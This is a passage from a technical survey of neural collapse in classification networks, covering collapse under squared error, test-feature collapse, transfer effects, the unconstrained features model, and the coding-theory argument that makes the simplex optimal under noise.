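Rupa studied when collapse sets in, mainly in fully connected networks on MNIST. Unlike the founding experiment, Rupa switched from cross-entropy to squared error after 200 epochs. Squared error penalises the distance between the scores and a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The switch was necessary for collapse in that setup, since cross-entropy alone left the trace ratio between about 0.08 and 0.13. The results below describe collapse under squared error.

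Networks with five hidden layers collapsed an average of 297 epochs after training began, and networks with seven collapsed after 340. Networks with two and three layers took 273 and 250 epochs, respectively, but Rupa judged these by a looser threshold (0.05 instead of 0.01), so the three-layer networks may appear faster only because of the threshold. Widening the layers sped up collapse, from 383 epochs at 128 units per layer to 257 at 1,024.

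The activation, the nonlinear function applied to each unit's sum, mattered more. The piecewise-linear ReLU and LeakyReLU reached the strict threshold. Among the smooth activations, tanh and GELU reached only the loose threshold, and SiLU didn't cleanly cross either within a thousand epochs.

Raising weight decay sped up collapse only up to a point. With Adam and five layers, a weight decay of 0.00001 gave collapse after 380 epochs, and 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave it after 290 and 297. At 0.0005 none of the three runs collapsed, and NC1 stalled at about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues, who treat collapse as a matter of degree, count a similar value for Adam as strong collapse, but they compute NC1 by the pseudo-inverse formula, so the two values may not be directly comparable.

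Rupa found that networks of the same type, trained on the same dataset, collapsed at nearly the same average feature-vector length even when their width and weight decay differed. In the MNIST baseline, the length fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse. The value at collapse depended on the type of network and the dataset, and for a 20-layer ResNet it was 5.87 on MNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10. To test whether short features cause collapse, Rupa rescaled the last hidden layer just before the squared-error phase so that the average length started at 4.9, 16 or 49. All three groups collapsed at a length between 1.05 and 1.10, within about 30 epochs of one another. The length is therefore a marker of collapse rather than a cause. It also probably reflects the squared-error targets, because a simple calculation for ten classes with targets of 0 and 1 gives a length of 0.95.

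Rupa tried three optimiser settings but could not produce neural collapse in a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Rupa attributes this to the change of loss function, and Papyan and colleagues, who used cross-entropy throughout, did observe collapse with 100 and 1,000 classes.

All of these experiments used balanced classes. When class sizes are very unequal, the simplex is no longer expected. In a 2021 analysis of a simplified model, Fang and colleagues showed that the weight vectors of the rare classes can crowd together, which they called minority collapse.

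### Test accuracy after the training error reaches zero

Papyan and colleagues thought that collapse brought practical benefits. They reported that the networks became harder to fool with worst-case perturbations during the terminal phase. They also compared each network's test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error to its accuracy at the last epoch. The table gives the last-epoch accuracy in per cent, with the change since the zero-error epoch in brackets.

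| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56 (+0.16) | 99.71 (+0.39) | 99.70 (+0.05) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.31 (+0.39) | 93.64 (+0.35) | 94.35 (+0.17) |
| SVHN | 94.53 (+0.71) | 95.70 (+1.06) | 95.93 (+0.06) |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.65 (+0.80) | 89.44 (+0.72) | 91.19 (+0.05) |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.85 (+0.82) | 66.21 (+0.02) | 76.56 (−0.63) |
| STL-10 | 68.00 (+2.85) | 70.24 (+0.25) | 70.81 (+3.02) |
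| ImageNet | 50.12 (+2.86) | 64.45 (−0.96) | 62.38 (−2.66) |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points and a mean of 0.50. Most of the mean gain comes from three cases: VGG and DenseNet on STL-10, and VGG on ImageNet. Without them, the average change is about 0.1 points. Some of the other gains are tiny, such as 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which is five of 10,000 test images. The drops in accuracy are all on the two datasets with many classes, and the largest is for DenseNet on ImageNet.

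The selection of runs also biases the comparison, because Papyan and colleagues chose each learning rate for its test accuracy at the last epoch, which favours runs that happened to finish well. Two epochs of the same run differ in many ways besides the degree of collapse. The table therefore supports the modest claim that training past zero error usually did no harm and often helped a little, but it doesn't show that collapse was the reason.

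Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, tried to explain this. They proved, in a model where the features can move freely, that the smallest margin in the training set grows without limit as the cross-entropy loss goes to zero. They also derived an upper bound on the test error that tightens as the margins grow. On this account, the training examples nearest to a decision boundary keep moving away from it after the training error reaches zero, and the larger margins help the network classify new images correctly.

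The margin in the theorem is the raw difference between two scores, which a network can increase just by scaling up its classifier. A growing margin can therefore tighten the bound without changing test accuracy. To explain the gains, one would need to show that the margin grows relative to the size of the weights and features, and by a meaningful amount.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that collapse does not fully explain test accuracy. They fixed the classifier weights as a simplex before training and trained only the other layers, using three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated this ten times with the classes assigned to different corners of the simplex, and ten times with the simplex rotated, keeping the same random seed throughout. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, but their test accuracy differed considerably. Gao and colleagues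 suggest that because real networks never reach the perfectly even arrangement, some assignments suit the data better, such as those that leave cats slightly closer to dogs than to trucks.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a mixture of coupled and decoupled weight decay, keeping the total at 0.0005 and shifting the mixture step by step from fully decoupled (AdamW) to fully coupled (Adam). NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. MNIST is easy enough to leave little room for differences in accuracy. Still, networks that collapse to different degrees can have similar test accuracy, and equally collapsed networks can differ in it.

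### Whether test features collapse

Test accuracy depends only on which side of a decision boundary an image falls. Hui and colleagues asked whether the features of new images gather at points, and first made the definitions more precise. They considered only NC1, because the other properties mean little without it.

A training procedure shows train collapse if, as the number of training steps grows, the features of all training images in each class converge to a single point for that class. Weak test collapse requires the features of a new image to converge to one of C points, even if it is the wrong one. Strong test collapse requires them to converge to the point for the image's most probable true class. Both kinds of test collapse must hold for training sets of every size, with only the training time going to infinity.

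Strong test collapse is an unrealistic requirement. It would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images, and anyone could then determine the best possible label for any new image from the position of its features. Weak test collapse is possible. Hui and colleagues describe how to construct it by training a network as usual, then adding layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted class, so that every input maps to one of C points.

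They also show that neither collapse on the training images nor good test accuracy implies the other. A network can collapse perfectly on its training images and act like a random function on other images. A network that hasn't finished one pass through its training images can't have collapsed on them, but it may classify new images as well as one trained for far longer.

They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 for 80,000 steps of SGD, which is about 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. They again measured collapse with the ratio of traces. For weak test collapse, they replaced the class means with the centres that a clustering algorithm found in the test features without using the labels.

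The weak version matters because misclassified images alone keep the strong measure above zero. Suppose every test feature from ten classes lies exactly on a corner of a simplex, but a share e of each class lies on the wrong corners, spread evenly over the other nine. Each test class mean then shrinks towards the global mean by the factor a = 1 − 10e/9, and the ratio is 1/a² − 1.

| Test error | Example | Lowest possible strong test ratio |
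|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | MNIST | 0.009 |
| 10% | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 |
| 30% | STL-10 | 1.25 |

In this idealised case the weak ratio would be exactly zero. When Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training ratio fell towards zero, but both test ratios levelled off well above zero, with the weak one lower than the strong one. The strong test ratio did not approach zero in any combination of dataset and network they tried. Classification errors therefore explain part of the test scatter, but the features of new images are also spread out around the points where they cluster.

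Su and colleagues saw the same failure on test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used the pseudo-inverse version of NC1, so the failure appears with both formulas, and at least some of the test scatter lies in directions that can change a label.

Hui and colleagues then varied the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18, and also trained a VGG-11 on subsets of Fashion-MNIST of different sizes. With more training images, the test features scattered less and the training features scattered more. They stopped each run at a set training loss, and they expect that the training scatter would vanish for every size with unlimited training. At any finite time, though, the network with the most tightly collapsed training features can do worst on new images, because it had fewer images to fit.

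### When collapse harms transfer

Collapse discards whatever distinguishes images of the same class, and that information may be needed later. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. If the network collapses fully, even on new images, only two feature vectors remain. A classifier using those features can then output at most two of the ten original labels, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

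They tested a milder version. On MNIST they trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images to separate odd from even digits. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 images to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved each network at several points during this training, then gave each saved copy a new last layer and trained it further to name the digit or object. The copies with more collapse on the first task were less accurate on the second.

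The MNIST result is shaky because its second stage had only 100 test images, compared with 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Saved copies of the network that have collapsed more have usually also trained longer on the coarse task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of collapse from that of general over-specialisation. It also tests the least favourable case for collapse, because the new classes are subdivisions of the old ones. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion, with a theory in which collapse carries over to new images and even to classes the network never saw.

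### Whether test features should collapse with more data

Galanti and colleagues measured the scatter of a class relative to its distance from another class, which they link to how easily the features separate into clusters, on both training and test images. Hui and colleagues reply that this isn't test collapse by their own definition. If the number of training images can grow without limit, new images become statistically like the training images, and the gap between training and test closes for almost any method. The gap is harder to close when the training set is fixed and only the training time grows.

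Kothapalli and colleagues take a middle position in their review. They hold that how far test features collapse depends on the data, and that the measures may fall as the training set grows. The experiment with different training set sizes fits this view, since it supports a gradual tightening of test features with more data and shows no sign of the abrupt convergence seen on training images.

A theorem by Gao and colleagues shows more concretely how accuracy on new images depends on the training data. Suppose the network can stretch distances between inputs by at most a factor L. If a training image has a large enough margin, then every image within a certain distance of it gets the same label. That distance is the margin divided by the product of L and the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. A new image is therefore classified correctly if such a training image of its own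 class lies that close. The expected accuracy then depends on how many of these neighbourhoods it takes to cover all the images a class could contain.

For photographs the number is extremely large, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to low-dimensional data. They give a second bound that avoids the covering argument, but it is no more useful in practice. With 5,000 images per class and 32 features, as in some of their CIFAR-10 networks, the guaranteed accuracy is below zero unless every feature vector is shorter than about 0.4.

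### A noisy copy and a new image

Unlike a new photograph, a noisy copy of a training image has an original that the network has trained on hundreds of times, and it always lies close to that original. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR image by about √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7. Brightening every pixel by a tenth moves it by 5.5, and two different photographs of cats usually differ by more than that.

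Su and colleagues found that the collapse measures on training images with this much noise were hardly distinguishable from those on clean training images. On clean test images, however, the same kinds of network didn't collapse. Neither result predicts the other, because the first depends on the network's behavior close to its training images and the second on its behavior between them.

Stability under noise and test collapse can occur separately, as two artificial networks show. The first stores its training images, gives any input within a distance of 2 from one of them the features of that image's class, and gives every other input arbitrary features. It would pass the noise test almost perfectly but show no test collapse. The second, which Hui and colleagues built by hand, has features that are a code for its predicted class. It shows perfect weak test collapse, but if a training image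 lies close to a decision boundary, a little noise can flip the prediction and change the features to another class's code.

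## Why training produces this arrangement

Most theories of neural collapse model the features of the training images, the linear classifier and the loss, but not the images themselves. They work out which arrangement of the features and classifier minimizes the loss. This is enough to derive all four properties, but not to predict how noise in the images affects them. Some newer analyses therefore include the images, the earlier layers or both.

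### Features as free variables

In a real network, the features of an image come from the weights in the earlier layers, and changing those weights to move one image's features also moves the features of other images. The unconstrained features model, which Mixon and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops this link. It treats the feature vector of every training image as a list of numbers that training can set to anything. With N training images in C classes of n images each, the task is to minimise

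(1/N) Σ_i loss(h_i) + (λ_W/2) Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

over the weight vectors w_c, the biases and all N feature vectors h_i at once. Here loss(h_i) is the loss of image i given its features and its label. The small positive numbers λ_W and λ_H set the strength of the penalties on large weights and large features.

The usual justification for treating features as free variables is that modern networks have enough weights to produce almost any features for their training images. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, point to experiments in which networks collapsed even on randomly assigned labels. Collapse on training images therefore doesn't require the images of a class to have anything in common.

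The penalties are also necessary. Cross-entropy alone has no minimum. Squared error has one, but Tirer and Bruna note that without penalties infinitely many arrangements reach it, and many of them aren't collapsed. In practice, weight decay penalizes the weights of every layer, not the features. Zhou and colleagues argue that the effect is similar, since small weights in every layer keep the features small as long as the inputs are bounded.

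### Why each class shrinks to a point

Hold the weight vectors and biases fixed for a moment. The objective then splits into N separate problems, one per image:

(1/N) loss(h_i) + (λ_H/2) ‖h_i‖²

The cross-entropy loss is convex in the features, meaning its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The squared length is strictly convex, meaning its graph lies below the segment everywhere between the two points. Their sum is therefore strictly convex too, and it can't have two different minimisers because the point halfway between them would have a lower value than either.

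Each image thus has exactly one best feature vector. Only the label distinguishes one image's problem from another's, so two cat photographs have the same solution. For squared error the solution even has a formula,

h = (WᵀW + Nλ_H I)⁻¹ Wᵀ(y − b)

where W has the weight vectors as its rows, b lists the biases and y lists the 0-and-1 targets. At the minimum of the whole objective, every feature vector must solve its own problem, so each class sits at a single point. This is NC1, and it holds for any positive λ_H and for classes of any size.

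The penalty also removes any scatter perpendicular to the weight vectors, because that scatter makes the features longer without changing the logits. Such scatter kept growing in Xu and Liu's ImageNet network, so real training doesn't always act like a direct penalty on the features.

### Why the class means form a simplex

The vector h_c denotes the feature vector that all images of class c now share. The cross-entropy loss of an image depends on its margins, the amounts by which the true class outscores each of the other C − 1 classes. The argument from margins to the simplex has three steps.

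1. Equal margins are cheapest. An image's loss is log(1 + Σ e^(−m)), summed over its margins m. Narrowing one margin raises the loss by more than widening another by the same amount lowers it. For a given average margin m̄, the loss is therefore lowest when every margin equals m̄.

2. Alignment gives the widest average margin for a given penalty. Collecting terms makes the biases cancel and leaves

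   m̄ = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_c ⟨w_c − w̄, h_c⟩

   where w̄ is the average weight vector. A nonzero w̄ adds to the penalty but not to the margin, so at the minimum the weight vectors sum to zero. For given total squared lengths, the inner products are largest when every h_c is the same multiple of w_c. This is NC3.

3. Together, these conditions fix the angles. The biases turn out to be equal, so equal margins mean that ‖w_c‖² exceeds ⟨w_c, w_c′⟩ by the same amount g for every pair of classes. The inner products of w_c with all C weight vectors add up to zero, so C‖w_c‖² = (C − 1)g. Every weight vector then has the same length and every pair the same inner product, so the earlier calculation of the simplex angle applies. The weight vectors form a simplex, and so do the class features, which are multiples of them. This is NC2.

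The penalties decide the size of the simplex. It is cheapest to spend the same amount of penalty on the weights as on the features, which gives w_c = √(nλ_H/λ_W) h_c. Only one unknown remains, and the objective becomes

log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−m̄)) + κm̄, with κ = (C − 1)√(nλ_Wλ_H).

When the penalized loss is at its minimum, the softmax still gives the wrong classes a total probability of κ. With ten classes of 5,000 images each, λ_W = 0.0005 and λ_H = 0.0000005, κ is about 0.01 and the margin is about 6.8. Heavier penalties shrink the simplex, and once κ reaches (C − 1)/C, the loss is lowest when all weights and features are zero.

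Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved that simplex arrangements are the only global minimisers of this penalised cross-entropy objective. They also showed that at every other point where the gradient vanishes, the objective curves downwards in some direction, so a method that can escape such points ends at a simplex. When they fixed the classifier of a ResNet-18 as a simplex and reduced the feature dimension to the number of classes, memory use fell by more than 20% with no loss of test accuracy.

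Zhu and colleagues concluded that collapse depends little on the choice of optimiser, whereas Zhao and colleagues later found large differences between optimisers. These findings are compatible because the theorem applies to methods that minimise the loss plus squared-length penalties. AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay, doesn't minimise that sum.

Squared error leads to nearly the same arrangement, but the bias matters more than it does with cross-entropy. Tirer and Bruna proved that the class features are perpendicular with no bias term and form a simplex with an unpenalised bias. The difference comes from the targets of 1 and 0. Without a bias, perpendicular vectors produce these scores directly, while an unpenalised bias can supply the average score of 1/C, so the features only have to produce the differences from that average. Zhou and colleagues showed that the features still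 form a simplex when the penalty on the bias is below a threshold of q/(1 − q), where q = C√(nλ_Wλ_H), and that above it they are somewhere between a simplex and perpendicular. With the penalties from the cross-entropy example, q is about 0.011, and an unpenalised bias gives a score of 0.99 for the true class and 0.001 for each of the others.

### How NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4

Papyan and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2, without assuming anything about how the features arose. Their proof requires only that the classifier is the best possible one for its features. Webb and Lowe had derived this classifier for squared error in 1990. If M is the matrix with the centred class means m_c as its columns, and **1** is a column of ones, then

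W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T⁺ and b = (1/C) **1** − W μ_G.

- By NC1, the within-class covariance is zero, so Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/C. Substituting this gives W = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M.
- By NC2, M has C − 1 equal nonzero singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. Call their common value s. The pseudo-inverse of such a matrix is its transpose divided by s², so w_c = m_c/s². The weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, which is NC3.
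- With these weights and biases, the score of class c is ⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩/s² + 1/C. Since the centred means have equal lengths, the class with the highest score is also the class with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

In the three-class drawing with unit-length means, s² is 1.5. A collapsed cat feature scores 1/1.5 + 1/3 = 1 for cat and −0.5/1.5 + 1/3 = 0 for dog and for truck, and these scores match the targets exactly.

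For cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues replaced the Webb–Lowe formula with the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues. On collapsed simplex features, the shortest weight vectors that achieve a given margin are again proportional to the centred means. They also showed that the simplex is the best arrangement against random noise in the features, but this does not explain how training reaches it.

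The proof shows why the four properties usually appear together and when some can appear without the others. In Zhao and colleagues' AdamW run, NC1 and NC2 were low but the weight vectors didn't line up with the class means. Adam and its variants don't in general turn a classifier towards the widest gap between classes, so the proof's premise doesn't hold for that run.

### Why real networks stop short of exact collapse

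In the free-feature model, every positive penalty below the limit gives exact collapse. Measured values level off above zero. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, attribute this to the earlier layers, since a deep layer can't rearrange the features it receives at will. They use squared error without a bias and add a term to the objective,

(β/2N) Σ_i ‖h_i − h_i⁰‖²

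where h_i⁰ is the feature vector of image i at an earlier layer. A large β represents a short, simple stretch of network between the two layers, perhaps only one layer, that can't move the features far.

When β is large, the best features lie one small step down the original objective from the earlier ones, with the classifier always refitted. Tirer and colleagues proved that the trace ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) falls all along this downhill path, so the later layer has a lower but still nonzero ratio. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, adding up to ten hidden layers one at a time and freezing the earlier ones. Both the ratio and the pseudo-inverse version of NC1 fell as the network grew.

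They also calculated that, when the earlier features are already close to collapse, a deviation within a class is multiplied to first order by a factor between 1 − √(λ_H/λ_W)/β and 1. If β is 100 and the two penalties are equal, the deviation shrinks by at most 1%. The influence of one class's deviation on another class is at most 2λ_H(1 − √(λ_Hλ_W))/β, or about 0.0002 if β is again 100 and both penalties are 0.01. A class that starts out scattered therefore mostly stays scattered and has little effect on other classes.

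Certain deviations that shift a whole class without changing its scatter don't shrink at all. They can distort the simplex but don't affect NC1, which fits the common finding that NC1 gets closer to zero than NC2.

The formulas imply that penalizing the features does more for collapse than penalizing the classifier. Tirer and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a baseline weight decay of 0.0005 in every layer. They doubled or removed the decay in either the last layer alone or all the earlier layers. Changing it in the earlier layers affected NC1 and NC2 more than changing it in the last layer, under both squared error and cross-entropy. Doubling the decay brought the network closer to collapse, and removing it left the network further away. This holds only while the network still reaches zero training error. NC1 stalled in Rupa's runs with heavy weight decay,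 so the benefit has a limit.

### Bringing the network back

Jacot and colleagues, who study collapse in wide networks, raise two objections to free features. Gradient descent on free features follows a different path from gradient descent on a network's weights, and the plain penalty on feature length may differ from the actual penalty for producing those features from particular images.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answer the objection about the weight-decay penalty in very deep networks. Each block in a ResNet adds a change to its input, and many small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Suppose a one-dimensional network with L blocks must multiply its input by e² ≈ 7.4. If each block multiplies by 1 + x, the total penalty is proportional to Lx², which shrinks as L grows.

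| Blocks L | Weight x in each block | Total Lx² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.39 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.041 |

With enough blocks, a network can therefore move its training images almost anywhere in feature space while adding almost nothing to the regularization penalty, which is what the free-feature model assumes. For the proof, Súkeník and colleagues construct a network that moves one training image at a time to its target. The best networks must do at least as well as this one, so their features on the training images approach the free-feature optimum as the number of blocks L grows, at a rate of about 1/√L. The theorem covers both cross-entropy and squared error.

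The main assumptions are balanced classes, distinct training images, layer normalisation (which fixes the length of the feature vectors), a constant penalty on the weights and one linear layer per block. Many practical ResNets have two or more layers per block, and adding blocks then no longer lowers the total penalty. Two weights of size x multiply to x², so x must be about √(a/L) for L blocks to reach a factor of e^a, and the total penalty does not depend on L. For such networks, Súkeník and colleagues have to assume weight decay that weakens with depth in all layers but the last, and they give a dataset on which collapse fails without it.

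The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, not the solution that training finds. To test whether the result holds in practice, ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks were trained for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. The measures of NC1 to NC3 improved with depth. Some runs were unstable, so the reported results include only those that converged.

Residual connections seem to affect whether the simplex is optimal. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, cite earlier work on free-feature models with several nonlinear layers and more than two classes. In those models the best solutions still satisfy NC1, but an arrangement with fewer dimensions can achieve a lower loss than the simplex. With residual connections, the extra layers can pass their input through unchanged without increasing the loss, and the simplex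 is optimal again.

### Bringing the images back

Wu and Mondelli study a three-layer network whose features are a definite function of the image,

h(x) = E[a σ(uᵀx)]

where σ is a smooth activation and the average runs over infinitely many hidden units, each with input weights u and output weights a. A linear classifier sits on top. They assume bounded inputs, squared error, weight decay and a little random noise in the training updates.

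NC1 holds approximately wherever both the loss and the gradient are small. When the gradient is small, weight decay has removed nearly everything in the features that doesn't help the classifier, so the features lie almost entirely in the span of the classifier's weight vectors. When the loss is also small, the scores nearly match the targets. Within that span, only one feature vector can give a particular set of scores, so images with the same label must have nearly the same features, as NC1 requires.

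Wu and Mondelli then prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches such points. Their proof requires extremely weak penalties, because the bound on 1/λ contains the sixth power of the number of training images. For 30,000 images, that factor alone is about 7 × 10²⁶. They also trained finite networks on 30,000 MNIST digits, regrouped into three classes, with a penalty of 0.0001, and NC1 still fell to a low value. The result does not cover NC2 or NC3.

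Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, need no weight decay at all. They assume that any two images of the same class have a positive inner product and any two images of different classes a negative one, a strong condition that some simple real datasets meet approximately. They train a two-layer ReLU network from very small starting weights with infinitely small steps. Up to an overall scale, an image x of class k ends up with the features

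h(x) = s_k ⟨u_k, x⟩ φ_k

where s_k is a constant, φ_k is a direction in feature space that belongs to the class, and u_k is the direction in pixel space that gives the class the widest margin. The features of a class collapse onto a line rather than a point, since images with a larger ⟨u_k, x⟩ have longer feature vectors. The class directions are perpendicular because ReLU outputs are never negative.

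The data can also determine whether a collapsed network classifies new examples well. According to *CÆNL* (2026), Hong and Ling found that shallow ReLU networks can collapse on the training images and still classify new ones badly when the signal in the data is weak. But for certain well-separated classes, Wu and Mondelli prove that NC1 occurs together with a test error that shrinks with more data.

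### Perturbed images

The free-feature model can't predict how noise changes an image's features. It contains one feature vector per training image and no function that turns pixels into features, so a noisy copy has no features in the model.

Two of the richer theories do not establish that collapse is stable under input noise. Súkeník and colleagues analyse a real architecture, but their theorem restricts only the features of the training images, so the network in their proof could map inputs near a training image to any features. The shrinking factors of Tirer and colleagues do not describe the effect of noise either. They compare the best features for two different sets of earlier features, with the classifier refitted each time, whereas a noise test sends a new input through a fixed network.

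Theories in which the features are a function of the image do better. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, express the trace ratio through a kernel Q(x, x′), which gives the inner product of the features of any two inputs. The squared distance between the features of an image x and its noisy copy x′ is then Q(x, x) − 2Q(x, x′) + Q(x′, x′). It is hard, however, to find a kernel that collapses. For Gaussian data, they proved that the standard kernel for training very wide networks with small steps shows no more collapse than the kernel of the untrained network. A kernel that adapts to the data came closer, but it didn't always follow the trends of the real networks. The network of Wu and Mondelli also assigns features to every input, and its smooth activation limits how abruptly they can change. But their theorems cover training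 images and test error, not noisy copies.

The formula of Min and colleagues gives the most direct answer. The hidden units that respond to an image of class k all have input weights along u_k. If a small perturbation δ leaves the same units active, the features change by s_k ⟨u_k, δ⟩ φ_k. Only the component of δ along u_k has any effect, and it makes the feature vector longer or shorter without turning it towards another class. This prediction is exact for a two-layer network on unusually well-separated data, but no comparable formula exists for the deep convolutional networks in which Su and colleagues measured the effect of noise.

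## Noise added to the features: the first stability argument

Papyan and colleagues counted stability against random noise among the benefits of neural collapse. They argued for it with a theorem from coding theory and an analogy with solving linear equations. In both arguments, the noise enters at the feature vector, after the hidden layers. Their experiments tested worst-case changes to images but not random ones.

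### Class means as codewords

The theorem leaves out the network altogether. A designer places C class means μ_c in feature space, none of them longer than 1. Chance then picks a class c, each with equal probability, and adds noise to its mean:

h = μ_c + z

Here z is Gaussian noise, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. The designer chooses both the means and the linear rule used to recover c from h.

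This is a classic communication problem, in which a transmitter sends one of C codewords over a noisy line and a receiver guesses which one was sent. The limit on length represents limited signal strength. Without it, the transmitter could make the noise negligible by scaling up every codeword.

In the theorem, z stands for the within-class scatter that remains late in training. Papyan and colleagues therefore let σ go to zero, as NC1 requires, and asked which class means then give the fewest mistakes. Their main purpose was to explain NC2. Using the theorem as evidence of stability goes beyond that purpose and treats a random disturbance as if it were ordinary scatter between images of the same class.

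### The error exponent

As σ shrinks, the error rate of every sensible design goes to zero, so the designs differ only in how fast it falls. Papyan and colleagues measure this with the large-deviation error exponent:

β = −lim σ² log P(error), as σ → 0

Roughly speaking, the error rate falls like e^(−β/σ²), so a larger β is better.

Suppose two codewords are a distance d apart. The best rule confuses them when the noise pushes the feature vector more than d/2 toward the wrong codeword. The Gaussian density at distance r from its centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2σ²). For small σ, nearly all the errors come from pushes close to the shortest sufficient length, r = d/2, so their probability falls like e^(−d²/8σ²). With C codewords, errors between the closest pair dominate because errors between more distant pairs die out faster. The best possible exponent is therefore Δ²/8, where Δ is the smallest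 distance between any two codewords.

It remains to find the largest possible Δ. Papyan and colleagues do this through a series of lemmas, but averaging over pairs is quicker. The squared distances between all pairs of codewords add up to

C Σ‖μ_c‖² − ‖Σμ_c‖²

This is at most C², because no codeword is longer than 1. There are C(C − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2C/(C − 1), and the smallest can't exceed the average. Hence

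Δ² ≤ 2C/(C − 1) and β ≤ C/(4(C − 1)).

A design reaches this bound only if every codeword has length 1, the codewords sum to zero and the distances between them are all equal. These conditions make the cosine between any two codewords −1/(C − 1), so only a simplex reaches the bound. The matching linear rule uses the codewords as weight vectors, with zero biases, as in NC3.

### Ten classes

With ten classes, any two class means in the simplex are √(20/9) ≈ 1.49 apart, so the midpoint between them is 0.745 from each. If the noise has standard deviation 0.2 per coordinate, that is 3.7 standard deviations. The noise moves the features of a cat image past the midpoint towards the dog mean with probability 0.000097, about 1 in 10,000.

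A cat can also be mistaken for any of the other eight classes. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture*, give a formula for the overall rate when all codewords have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine k:

P(correct) = E[Φ(W + √(1 − k)/σ)^(C−1)]

W is a standard Gaussian number, Φ(t) is the probability that such a number falls below t, and E is the average over W. The table applies the formula to ten classes and compares the simplex (k = −1/9) with perpendicular codewords (k = 0).

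| Noise per coordinate | Simplex, error towards one given class | Simplex, any error | Perpendicular codewords, any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0097% | 0.081% | 0.17% |
| 0.3 | 0.65% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 29% | 33% |

The simplex does best in every row, but the amount of noise matters far more than the arrangement. Mulgund (2026), in *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima*, shows that a simplex for C classes performs as well as perpendicular codewords whose squared length is C/(C − 1) times greater. Those codewords are about 5% longer for ten classes and 0.05% longer for a thousand. Protection against noise depends mostly on how long the codewords are relative to the noise, which the theorem takes as given. The simplex, which the theorem shows is the best design under the length limit, can still fail 29% of the time.

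Low error doesn't require much collapse either. If the noise of 0.2 were the natural scatter of a class, NC1 would be 0.32 by the formula of Papyan and colleagues, more than six times the value that Zhao and colleagues measured in their collapsed ResNet on Fashion-MNIST. Yet fewer than one feature vector in a thousand would get the wrong label.

### Noise that doesn't vanish

The exponent describes only the limit of zero noise, but any real disturbance has a definite size. The exponent depends on the distance between the closest pair of codewords, not on how many other pairs are nearly as close. At moderate noise, a design with one slightly closer pair and more room elsewhere might make fewer mistakes overall. *Some Comments on the Strong Simplex Conjecture* (Lazich, Senger and Bossert, 2012) recounts that Shannon had raised this possibility by 1950, noting that a code with the largest minimum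 distance is good but need not be the best.

When Papyan and colleagues published their theorem, the weak simplex conjecture, which says that the simplex is best at every noise level, was a famous open problem. Coding theorists had long before proved that the simplex is optimal as the noise goes to zero. Balitskiy, Karasev and Tsigler (2017), in *Optimality of codes with respect to error probability in Gaussian noise*, cite earlier proofs for signal energy going to infinity, which is equivalent.

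Mulgund proved the full conjecture in July 2026, with a computer-checked version of the proof. Mulgund and, independently, Su, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the Su and colleagues who measured collapse under noise) then showed that every other arrangement is strictly worse at every noise level. This holds even if codewords may be shorter than the limit, as in Papyan and colleagues' setting. For noise of this kind, the restriction to vanishing noise is therefore no longer needed.

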